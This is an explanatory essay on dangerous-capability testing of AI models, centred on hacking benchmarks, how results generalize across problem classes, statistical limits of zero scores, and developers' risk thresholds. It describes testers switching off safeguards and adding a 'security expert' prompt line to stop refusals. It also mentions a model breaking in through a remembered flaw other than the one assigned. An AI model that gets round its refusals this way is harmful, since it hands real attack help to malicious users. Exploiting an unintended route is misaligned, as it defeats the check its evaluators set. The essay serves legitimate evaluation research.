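# Measuring Whether Dangerous AI Skills Generalize Across Whole Classes of Problems

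## What a dangerous-capability test is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a skill that could help somebody do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Companies and governments use the results to judge whether a model is safe to release, to whom, and with what protections. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release largely because it was so good at hacking. In most such tests, the tester draws up a list of tasks, runs the model on each one and counts the successes. The tasks are only a sample from the much larger set of attacks, targets and flaws that the tester had in mind, and people want to know how the model would do across that larger set.

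Dangerous capability is separate from bad behaviour, because a perfectly obedient model may help a malicious user, and a disobedient one may be too weak to hurt anybody. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it loosens a constraint that kept a particular actor from causing a particular harm. For example, a user who gets a very good explanation of uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges. So even a perfect score on a list of tasks is only part of an estimate of risk, which also depends on who is using the model and what they already have.

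### Who runs the tests, and on which version of the model

Developers do much of this testing themselves. Governments also test new models before release, through Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). So do independent organisations such as METR and Epoch AI, both of which tested Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI had one week to test an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In that week it ran hundreds of hacking challenges, had the model assist human specialists with real-world tasks, and found software flaws that nobody had known about. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports complaints about short testing windows, limited access to the models and the cost of the benchmarks.

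Testers often switch off a model's safeguards before a test, because a model that refuses to attack a server scores zero, just like a model that doesn't know how. The difference matters because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Anthropic therefore tests "helpful-only" snapshots, which are versions of the model without the safeguards or the training against harmful requests. For Opus 4.6, it included every snapshot's scores in its final assessment so that a lower score from the released version could not hide a higher one from another snapshot.

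Researchers without such a version have to rely on the wording of their prompts. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) got refusals on ethical grounds with their first prompts, so they added a line telling the model that it was a security expert assessing a system. After that, only two of their eight models ever refused. Test conditions still vary, so anyone comparing two scores has to check whether safeguards were on for each. On the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, the scores for three of the company's other recent models come from runs with safeguards on, unless Anthropic notes otherwise.

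### The terms of a hacking test

Much of the public evidence comes from hacking tests, partly because a computer can check the results. A vulnerability is a security flaw in software, such as a login form that accepts an empty password. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw, such as a script that logs in through that form and downloads the customer list. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is an exercise in which the player attacks a deliberately flawed system and recovers a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof of success. In one common type, the player gets an encrypted file and the program that encrypted it, and the flag is the decrypted text.

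A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In one of the simplest scaffolds, a program runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the next prompt. Models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text usually shorter than a word. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may use on a task. For example, AISI let several models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its tests on a simulated corporate network.

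Then there is the number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving some task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A task that the model solves one time in ten therefore adds 0.10 to the score under pass@1, about 0.65 under pass@10 and about 0.96 under pass@30, even though the model and the task are the same. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) argues for many attempts because a motivated attacker would also keep trying. This is reasonable where a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker. Anthropic counts web applications among such targets, since an attacker can often practice on a local copy. Failure would probably matter more on a closely monitored network, so pass@1 seems more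 relevant there.

### One challenge, from prompt to flag

Cybench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built at Stanford University, includes a challenge named MOTP, for "multiple one-time password". The short prompt gives the address of a server, an instruction to capture the flag there, and a list of files. The files are the source code of a small website whose login page requires a username, a password and one-time passcodes. The model gets its own copy of the code, which contains a dummy flag, while the real flag is on the server.

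The model then works in rounds, each time writing a reflection on the latest information it received, a plan, and one command. The scaffold runs the command in an isolated environment with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and adds the output to the model's memory. The memory holds only the original prompt and the last three rounds. In the main 2024 experiments, a model had one attempt of up to 15 rounds.

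In rough outline, a successful run begins with the model opening the files and finding the two vulnerabilities. The programmer left a working username and password in one file, and another shows that the site checks passcodes carelessly, so the wrong kind of input can count as correct. The exploit is a login request that uses the leaked password and takes advantage of the careless check. The server replies with the flag, the model submits it, and a program compares it with the answer key, giving 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

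Because models in 2024 failed so many challenges outright, Zhang and colleagues also split each one into subtasks, small questions that lead toward the flag and allow partial credit. In their example run of MOTP, OpenAI's GPT-4o could not name the file that contained the passcode flaw, but it got the other four questions right, including the flag. However, the next question named the file, which gave the model the information it had missed. A flag is good evidence that the model got in, but it is harder to tell from the score how much of the problem the model solved on its own.

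### Forty challenges and twenty months

The benchmark has 40 challenges from four competitions, HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCert. The six categories are cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), forensics (reconstructing events from files and logs), exploitation and miscellaneous. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They granted that a CTF typically tests a single skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion may chain several flaws together. But they argued that well-chosen challenges could still stand in for real hacking.

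In the first results, from August 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 challenges (17.5%). Given a richer scaffold and scored on the best of three attempts, it reached 20%. One richer scaffold, which let the model manage a full terminal session, helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lowered GPT-4o's score from 17.5% to 10%. Without subtasks, no model solved any challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

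By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had completed 22 of 39 challenges, according to The Stack's report on Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records the end of the rise in scores.

| Reported | Model | Challenges run | Solved per single attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 60% | Anthropic |
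| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 82% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 93% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 100% | Anthropic |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Anthropic left out between one and five challenges each time, mostly for infrastructure reasons, and its scaffold gave the models more to work with than the 2024 scaffold did. It later found that its grader had marked some correct answers wrong, so some of the earlier scores are probably too low. Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 17.5% in the independent runs on Princeton HAL's *Cybench* leaderboard, while Anthropic reports 35.9% for the same model with ten attempts. These differences don't change the overall result. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges it was given in all ten trials, and it would still score 87.5% if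 it had failed the five it wasn't given.

A test is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic declared Cybench saturated with Opus 4.6, which solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts, and with Mythos Preview it judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative". Zhang and colleagues had meant Cybench to stay relevant for years, but it lasted twenty months. InterCode CTF, an easier set of challenges for high-school students, had become saturated earlier. By Anthropic's account, Claude models went from solving under a quarter of its challenges to nearly all of them in less than a year. Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, later in 2026, highlighted only newer cyber tests.

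Rising Cybench scores could mean that models have become better at hacking, or only at Cybench. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark. The worry has some basis. Zhang and colleagues recount a result from another CTF collection, in which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but earned no points on the 2023 finals, which came after its training data ended. They chose recent challenges for Cybench for that reason. But those challenges date from 2022 to 2024 and have public write-ups of their solutions, which Opus 4.6's training data could include because its web data runs to May 2025. However, Anthropic wrote new challenges to check the InterCode result and concluded that the improvement was real. Mythos Preview has also found previously unknown flaws in major operating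 systems and browsers, which it could not have done by remembering old challenges. Memorisation may have inflated the scores, but it is a poor explanation for the whole rise.

People who test models for a living complain instead that the tasks were too elementary to begin with. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that testers are measuring "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities" and are still very far from knowing whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. With some additional training and human expertise, Armadin's AI agents passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Slater has a commercial interest in this criticism because he sells AI-driven attack testing, but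 Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about Cybench even though it had high scores to advertise.

Low scores can also be hard to interpret. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues took failures on harder challenges as a sign that current agents posed limited risk. Anthropic similarly reasons that a model that cannot solve its exploitation challenges is unlikely to exploit real software, which is more complex and resists repeated attempts. This inference holds only if real attacks require the skills that the challenges test, and only if the model failed because it lacked those skills. A model could also score zero because it was limited to 15 rounds or could remember only three of them.

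A perfect score leaves open how a model would do on tasks outside the test, and so does a score of zero. Mythos Preview's 100% score, for example, covers 35 puzzles and excludes five others from the same collection. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quotes a researcher who says that benchmarks test specific tasks well but not the underlying capabilities.

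## Tasks, families and classes of problems

A tester needs definitions to say which untested problems a score is evidence about, because "a similar problem" could mean the same puzzle with the names changed, another flaw of the same type, or anything a hacker might try.

### Definitions

A task is one test item with its own pass or fail result, such as the MOTP challenge. A model's success rate on a task is the chance that it solves the task with a given scaffold, token budget and number of attempts.

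A task family is a set of variants of one task that look different but have the same solution. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built such families automatically with a tool named Evolve-CTF. One family starts from Dynastic, a decryption challenge from Cybench. The encrypting program shifts each letter along the alphabet by a distance that depends on the letter's position in the message, and the player has to work backwards. Evolve-CTF renames the program's variables, adds loops that never run, inserts meaningless comments and makes other such changes, for a total of 24 versions including the original. It also checks that the known solution still works on each one. Honarvar and colleagues stress that families test whether a model that solved the original could reason about the code or was relying on familiar names and layout, rather than testing new hacking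 skills.

A problem class is a group of tasks that call for the same kind of skill, though their solutions may differ. Primary Knowledge, another Cybench challenge, involves the widely used RSA cipher. Both it and Dynastic belong to the cryptography class, but the solution to one doesn't help with the other, so they are in different families. The distinction between families and classes matters when counting evidence. Honarvar and colleagues made 24 versions of each of 16 challenges, which gives 384 items but at most 16 different solutions.

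Class-level generalization is success across a problem class, including on members that the model has not met. To measure it, a tester has to state which tasks belong to the class, how likely each one is to come up, and which of them the model met in training or tuning. The model's success rate for the class is then a weighted average:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *p*₁ is the model's success rate on task 1, *w*₁ is the probability that task 1 comes up, and so on through the class. A model generalizes across the class if this average is high for the tasks it has not encountered. How high it needs to be depends on the harm. A model could also do well on a class by remembering published solutions to most of its tasks, so some researchers exclude the whole class from training before testing the model on it.

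### Four ways to draw the lines

Testers can sort tasks by type of flaw. The standard public catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community project run by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) puts the total at 956 weaknesses. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as failing to check what a user types into a form, and a vulnerability is one case of it in one program. The entries range from very general to very narrow. A MITRE "Class", such as "improper input validation", is typically independent of any programming language or technology, while a "Variant" concerns a certain type of product. A tester could draw a problem class at any level of the catalogue, not only the one MITRE calls "Class".

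For the test in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) built five web applications containing 118 known flaws from more than 20 CWE families, an average of fewer than six per family. Some flaw types overlap. The October 2026 version of the CWE catalogue adds an "Overlaps" relation for entries that cover some of the same ground, though MITRE expects it to be uncommon. Editors can now also record which aspect of a flaw an entry describes, such as a behaviour, a resource or a type of technology. MITRE renamed its "categories" as "groupings" because people kept confusing them with classes.

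CTF organisers sort challenges by category. Of the 40 challenges in Zhang and colleagues' Cybench, 16 are cryptography, eight web security, six reverse engineering, four forensics, four miscellaneous and two exploitation. The overall score therefore depends much more on cryptography than on exploitation. The miscellaneous category is a poor problem class because its challenges are grouped together only for not fitting the other categories.

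Another option is to sort tasks by target software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 tasks that each give a model a known vulnerability in real software and require it to produce a working exploit. Of these tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Splitting the results this way can change a ranking. Mythos Preview produced more exploits than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overall (157 to 120) but fewer on the kernel (12 to 22).

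ExploitGym's tasks can also be sorted by which defences the tester has switched on. One such defence is address randomisation, which puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory. Wang and colleagues define each task as a vulnerability paired with a particular setting of the defences. Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that switching off a defence that real users have changes the capability being measured.

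A single task can therefore belong to four classes at once. For example, exploiting a memory error in V8 with address randomisation switched on belongs to classes defined by flaw type, CTF category, target and defence. When someone claims that a model "generalizes", it helps to ask which of these classes they mean.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model has learnt to exploit missing input checks in online shops, and then does the same to a hospital's booking system it has never seen. This is a new task in a familiar class if tasks are grouped by type of flaw, but it belongs to a new class if they are grouped by target. The result is evidence that the model's skill with this type of flaw carries over to new programs. It is not evidence that the model could exploit an unfamiliar type of flaw, even in an online shop. A tester who wants to measure the two abilities separately needs tasks that cover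 all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar flaws and familiar or unfamiliar programs.

Tasks that share a flaw and a program but differ in their defences are harder to assign to families. A family is defined by its solution, so two such tasks belong to the same family if the old exploit still works with the defence switched on, and to different families if the model has to find another way in, even though the vulnerable code is identical.

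Disguised code is a borderline case. In their heaviest transformation, Honarvar and colleagues encrypt the text inside a program and compress the result. The original flaw remains and the same exploit still works, so by their definition the disguised version stays in the family. But the player has to undo the disguise first, which is a separate skill, and the models they tested rarely managed it. A model may therefore fail a disguised version of Dynastic for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

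A model may also succeed in a way the task did not intend. In ExploitGym, a model that captures the flag can still fail, because an AI judge reviews the record of the attempt and rejects it if the model used a different, easier vulnerability or copied a publicly known exploit. A model that used an easier vulnerability has still broken into the program, so its run is evidence about that target but not about the type of flaw the task was meant to test.

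Some tasks need more than one skill. MOTP is categorized as a web challenge, but its two flaws, the leaked password and the careless passcode check, are unrelated. A model has to deal with both to solve the task. If it fails, it may have been stuck on either one, so a tester who sorts by type of flaw can't tell which class the failure belongs to.

"Hacking" is too broad to be a useful class, and "this flaw in this program" is so narrow that it is really a family. A class is useful to the extent that results on some of its members predict results on the others, and how well they do can change from one model to the next. Lee and Brumley found that the type of bug predicted how far public models got with V8 exploits, but made little difference for Mythos Preview.

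### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, ten from each of four classes. Model A solves five tasks in every class. Model B solves all ten in classes 1 and 2 and none in classes 3 and 4. Both solve 20 of the 40 tasks, so a leaderboard would list each at 50%.

Which of them is more dangerous depends on the attacker. The table shows the chance of success for four attackers, assuming that the rates from the test hold for new targets and that each target gets one independent attempt.

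| What the attacker needs to break | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One target from a random class | 50% | 50% |
| One particular target in class 3 | 50% | 0% |
| One target in a class of the attacker's choice | 50% | 100% |
| Four targets, one from each class | 6% | 0% |

The average is the right measure only for an attacker who takes whatever target comes up. A criminal who wants money from anyone can choose the class the model handles best, and would much prefer Model B. A spy whose only target is in class 3 has no use for Model B. Defenders who faced only Model B could concentrate on classes 1 and 2.

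*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), a paper on fairness, includes an example in which a system has reasonable overall accuracy but gets every case wrong for one group of people. Fairness researchers usually worry about the group for which a system does worst, but with a dangerous capability the concern is often the class in which the model does very well, because an attacker may need only that one.

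An obvious remedy is to publish more than the average. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues warned that aggregate scores limit understanding. According to the Santa Fe Institute, they also recommended releasing a model's result on every test item. Outsiders could then regroup the tasks by flaw, target or defence, and would not depend on the tester's choice of classes.

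Even a score for each class does not show whether a model solves the same tasks every time. Model A might score 50% on a class of ten tasks by always solving the same five, or by having an even chance on each of the ten. In the first case, more attempts gain the attacker nothing. In the second, ten attempts would solve any given task with a probability of 99.9%. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, describes a real case of this kind. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about small tables of data and a set of logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logical argument, but their results varied more from one table question to another, so retries would probably help more with the logical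 arguments.

### What a score of zero rules out

Suppose that a model solves none of 40 tasks. If the tasks are independent random draws from some population, and the model's true success rate on that population is *p*, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^40. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

A model with a true rate above about 7% would therefore fail all 40 tasks less than one time in 20. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tasks. To get it below 1%, a tester would need 299 failures and no successes.

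Now suppose that the tester first drew four classes at random from a large number of them, and then took ten tasks from each. Suppose too that success is all-or-nothing within a class, so that a model with the right skill solves every task in it and a model without the skill solves none. After the first task in a class, the other nine add no information. The tester has run 40 tasks but has only four independent results:

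1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.527

Even if the model could solve about 53% of the population, the tester would still see 40 failures about one time in 20.

Real classes are probably between these extremes. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With ten tasks per class and a correlation of 1, the 40 tasks count as four. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about seven, and the upper bound is roughly 34%. A tester who can run only 40 tasks would do better to take one from each of 40 random classes, which brings the bound back to 7% even if a model solves either all the tasks in a class or none.

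The 53% figure applies when the four classes stand for many others. If only these four matter, and a model can solve either every task in a class or none, one failure in each class is enough to show that the model fails in all four. If success within a class can be partial, ten failures leave an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate for that class. For a model that failed both of Cybench's exploitation tasks, the bound would be about 78%, even if the two tasks were a random draw from all exploitation challenges.

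Few benchmarks choose their tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most test-makers choose tasks deliberately or use whatever is available, which can bias a test in ways that no formula corrects. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with large ones. Exploit tests can have a similar bias. Wang and colleagues collected 403 candidate bugs in V8 and kept the 185 that they could validate, so their V8 results apply most directly to bugs that are practical to reproduce.

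Both bounds also assume that the grading is correct and that the attacker will run the model much as the tester did. With a better scaffold or more attempts, the same model may have a higher success rate, which the earlier failures don't bound. As Kaur points out, a reproduced success is strong evidence that a model can do something, but failures alone provide little evidence about whether it could do it under a different procedure.

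Neither bound covers kinds of tasks outside the population the tester sampled. A model's failure on 40 random web challenges puts no limit on its success against the Linux kernel. NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the fixed set of questions) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error, and some pairs of models that differ significantly on the fixed questions don't differ significantly on the wider population. But even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark.

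### What random samples can certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) asks when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a much larger set of tasks. The paper, by researchers at Purdue University and the University of Arizona, appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. It treats the model as a black box, meaning the tester can send queries and see the results but can't look inside. It uses "task family" for the whole set of tasks that a claim is about, which is closer to a problem class, or several, than to 24 versions of one puzzle.

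Their positive results are about averages. Random samples from one stated distribution of tasks are enough to estimate a model's average performance on that distribution, whatever the model is like inside. The number of samples needed grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as many samples. The estimate isn't guaranteed to hold for any other distribution.

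Testing a model on several distributions, which Wu and colleagues call environments, can multiply the number of samples needed. They prove that for some sets of *m* environments, any method of testing needs on the order of *m*/*ε*² samples to estimate the model's performance in every one. Finding only the environment with the highest error rate is no easier in such cases. The mathematics is the same if the tester counts successful attacks instead of errors. So if problem classes are unrelated, finding the one in which a model is most dangerous can take about as much testing as measuring all of them.

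Testing is cheaper when environments overlap. The tester can then draw tasks from one shared pool and weight each result according to how common that task is in each environment. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of samples on the order of

(1 + *V*) log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²

is enough, where *δ* is the permitted chance of error and *V* measures how badly the best shared pool fits the environment that it fits worst. For four identical environments, 1 + *V* is 1. For four that have no tasks in common, it is 4. Overlap here means that the same tasks turn up in more than one environment. Two classes that call for similar skills but share no tasks get no discount, because the theorem assumes nothing about how the model works.

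The negative result concerns a stronger kind of claim, for example that a model gets every sum right or never breaks a rule. Wu and colleagues study Boolean circuits, which are simple networks of logic gates that turn a string of *n* bits into a 0 or a 1. If a 1 marks a failure, the tester's job is to estimate how many of the 2^*n* possible inputs fail. The theorem says that with *T* queries, no method can be counted on to get within *M* of the true number for every circuit up to a given size, if

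*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2^(*n* − 2)

The result holds when *n* is large enough and the permitted size is at least a constant multiple of *n*. "Counted on" means being right with probability at least two thirds. The result covers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers.

The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails only on a randomly placed block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs. The tester will probably miss the block, and then the two circuits look the same. For example, a circuit with 20-bit inputs has about a million possible inputs, and a tester with 131 queries can't reliably tell a circuit with no failures from one with 2,001. This is consistent with the results about averages. If 131 random queries turn up no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.3%, or some 24,000 inputs, so the tester can conclude that failures are fairly rare but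 not that there are none.

The same argument works if a 1 marks an attack that the model can carry out. In principle, then, a model could fail a long run of tasks and still be capable of a small set of dangerous attacks. But this worst-case theorem shows only that no black-box method works for every circuit of the permitted size, not that tests of any particular model are misleading. Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for neural networks, including the kind behind today's language models, but they have proved it only for circuits.

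They also give an example in which a few tests are enough. A parity function reports whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if a model is known to compute some parity function, ten random tests would fail to detect a wrong one less than 0.1% of the time. Success on one input is therefore evidence about all the others. Only experiments can show whether one successful hack is similarly informative about other hacks.

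## The argument that single-task tests understate risk

Some researchers think that dangerous-capability tests make models look safer than they are. Their argument has four steps:

1. A test covers only a few of the tasks that an attacker might want done.
2. A model's skills extend beyond the tasks in the test.
3. Companies base their risk ratings on the results from those tasks.
4. So the ratings err towards too little concern.

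Developers and their critics both accept that the tests are incomplete. They disagree more about whether this means the tests understate risk, because a flawed test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

### Many tasks, few kinds of task

In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests he had developed with a team at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) said that developers at the time typically gave a model a few tasks and used the results to argue that it was safe to deploy. The tasks might include persuading somebody to donate $20 to charity or judging whether some code contained a vulnerability. He thought such claims were very hard to support, because the tasks would have to give comprehensive evidence that the model couldn't carry out "a whole bunch of different attacks".

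One objection is that tests have grown a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, was tested on an updated ExploitGym with 869 tasks, a set of 183 flaws to find, and 262 reverse-engineering tasks. The security company Irregular tested it on another 226 challenges. If tasks are a random sample, 400 of them are enough to estimate an average success rate to within about five percentage points.

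But these tasks are not a random sample, and many of them are closely related. The 262 reverse-engineering tasks come from only 19 programs. The 183 flaws are all in two JavaScript engines, and the 41 ExploitBench tasks that OpenAI ran all concern one of them, V8. So even a test with hundreds of tasks can miss most kinds of target. OpenAI's experts also had Astra look for unknown flaws in well-defended software, which is much closer to a real attack, but the company described results for only two targets, a browser and the core of an operating system.

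### What successes and failures prove

A model can do a task if at least one way of running it gets the task done, so a single success proves that it can. A failed test doesn't prove that it can't, because the test rules out only the ways of running the model that the testers tried. Prompts, tools or extra training that nobody has tried yet might still work.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a model's capability but a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. For example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory errors in one benchmark, but with a better scaffold it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

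Duvenaud makes the same point with a joke. A model that guessed his password just by looking at him would be terrifying, but a model that can't do that may still be dangerous. It is much easier to invent a task that would be alarming if a model passed it than one that would be reassuring if a model failed it.

Failures on the separate parts of an attack are not much more reassuring. Language models can pick up skills from material in the prompt, such as a manual or a few worked examples. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model might therefore narrowly fail every part of a dangerous task in testing, yet learn enough during a real attempt to complete it.

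The lower bound also has limits, because a success strictly proves only that the model can do that task under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a score on a standardised set of questions predicts results on other questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from such a set. They stress that a model may do much better outside the test. It could also do much worse, and a lower bound doesn't show which is more likely.

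A sceptic can object that a model's skills may be narrower than its successes suggest. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in through a different one it remembered.

The sceptic can also argue that if success on one task is evidence of success on similar tasks, failure should be evidence of failure on them. But a failure has more possible explanations. The model may have lacked the skill, or it may have lacked a tool, run out of tokens, refused the request or given its answer in the wrong format. A tester has to rule out the other explanations before treating the failure as evidence that the model lacks the skill across the class. A genuine success doesn't need these checks, though ExploitBench shows that an apparent success may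 not be genuine.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that if the worry is human misuse, testers only need to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model, rather than find everything it could do. Testers have some advantages, since they can use versions of the model without safety training and can train it further on dangerous tasks. If they still can't get an attack to work, a less capable attacker probably can't either.

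This gives a kind of practical upper bound, but it depends on the attacker. The testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a government with a large budget and its own specialists. The bound also weakens if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because attackers can then do most of what the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart also thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 were missing important kinds of attack or getting too little out of the models.

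### How companies get from scores to ratings

A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a company has promised to take steps such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

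In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find zero-days of every severity, and write working exploits for them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day is a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has strong defences. It can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The first definition clearly covers a class of problems, since no single exploit could show that a model can break into "many" systems.

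Anthropic and Google DeepMind also define their thresholds by what a model could do in the world. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low.

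Google DeepMind sets the "Critical Capability Levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum capabilities each would require. In cybersecurity, the harm is a model helping somebody to develop, prepare or carry out an attack. If its assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, the company deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

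Critics object to this step because it treats a failure to find a capability as evidence that the model lacks it. Google DeepMind does allow for error by setting "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. It also acknowledges that others may work much harder to bring out a model's capabilities than it does in its tests, and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

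Companies rely on expert judgment as well as scores to set their ratings. A defender of the companies could call this a strength, because experts can take account of things that a score leaves out. But outsiders can't check the experts' conclusion unless they know how the experts reached it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body of AI developers, sets out how a developer can argue that a model's risk is low. The simplest way is to compare the model with an older one already judged safe to release. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, it probably doesn't add much risk. The most direct but most expensive way is to simulate a large part of an attack and compare how far people get with and without the model.

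The other option is to look for a bottleneck, a step that experts think an attacker can't skip. This is probably the best answer to the complaint about small samples. If every route to some harm requires the same skill, a model without that skill can't complete any route, so a tester doesn't have to sample them all.

But this argument depends on the experts being right about the bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that can't think of new biological threats may still help in ways that nobody tested, and that an attacker could use a second model to fill the first one's gaps. Its guidance says to allow for better techniques, to consider treating results as valid for a limited time, and to interpret negative results from simulations cautiously. The developers' official position is therefore fairly close to their critics'. They think that failures can support a finding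 of low risk, as long as somebody explains why these particular failures matter.

In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would publish test results, many of them strong, and then state that the model wasn't too dangerous, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level CTF challenges. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models couldn't do well enough on such challenges to be dangerous, and didn't say what score would have changed its mind. The complaint was about the companies' reasoning, and a model could be safe even if its developer had explained why badly.

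### The Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra in 2026 are a good test of whether things have improved. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had a Critical capability. Tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in cybersecurity and autonomous coding, and experts' assessments were consistent with those results. Although OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra met the definition of Critical, it tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

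By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company has rated at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with new safeguards and repeated the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026).

The evidence was much stronger than a score on old puzzles. Because of the doubts about ExploitBench, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

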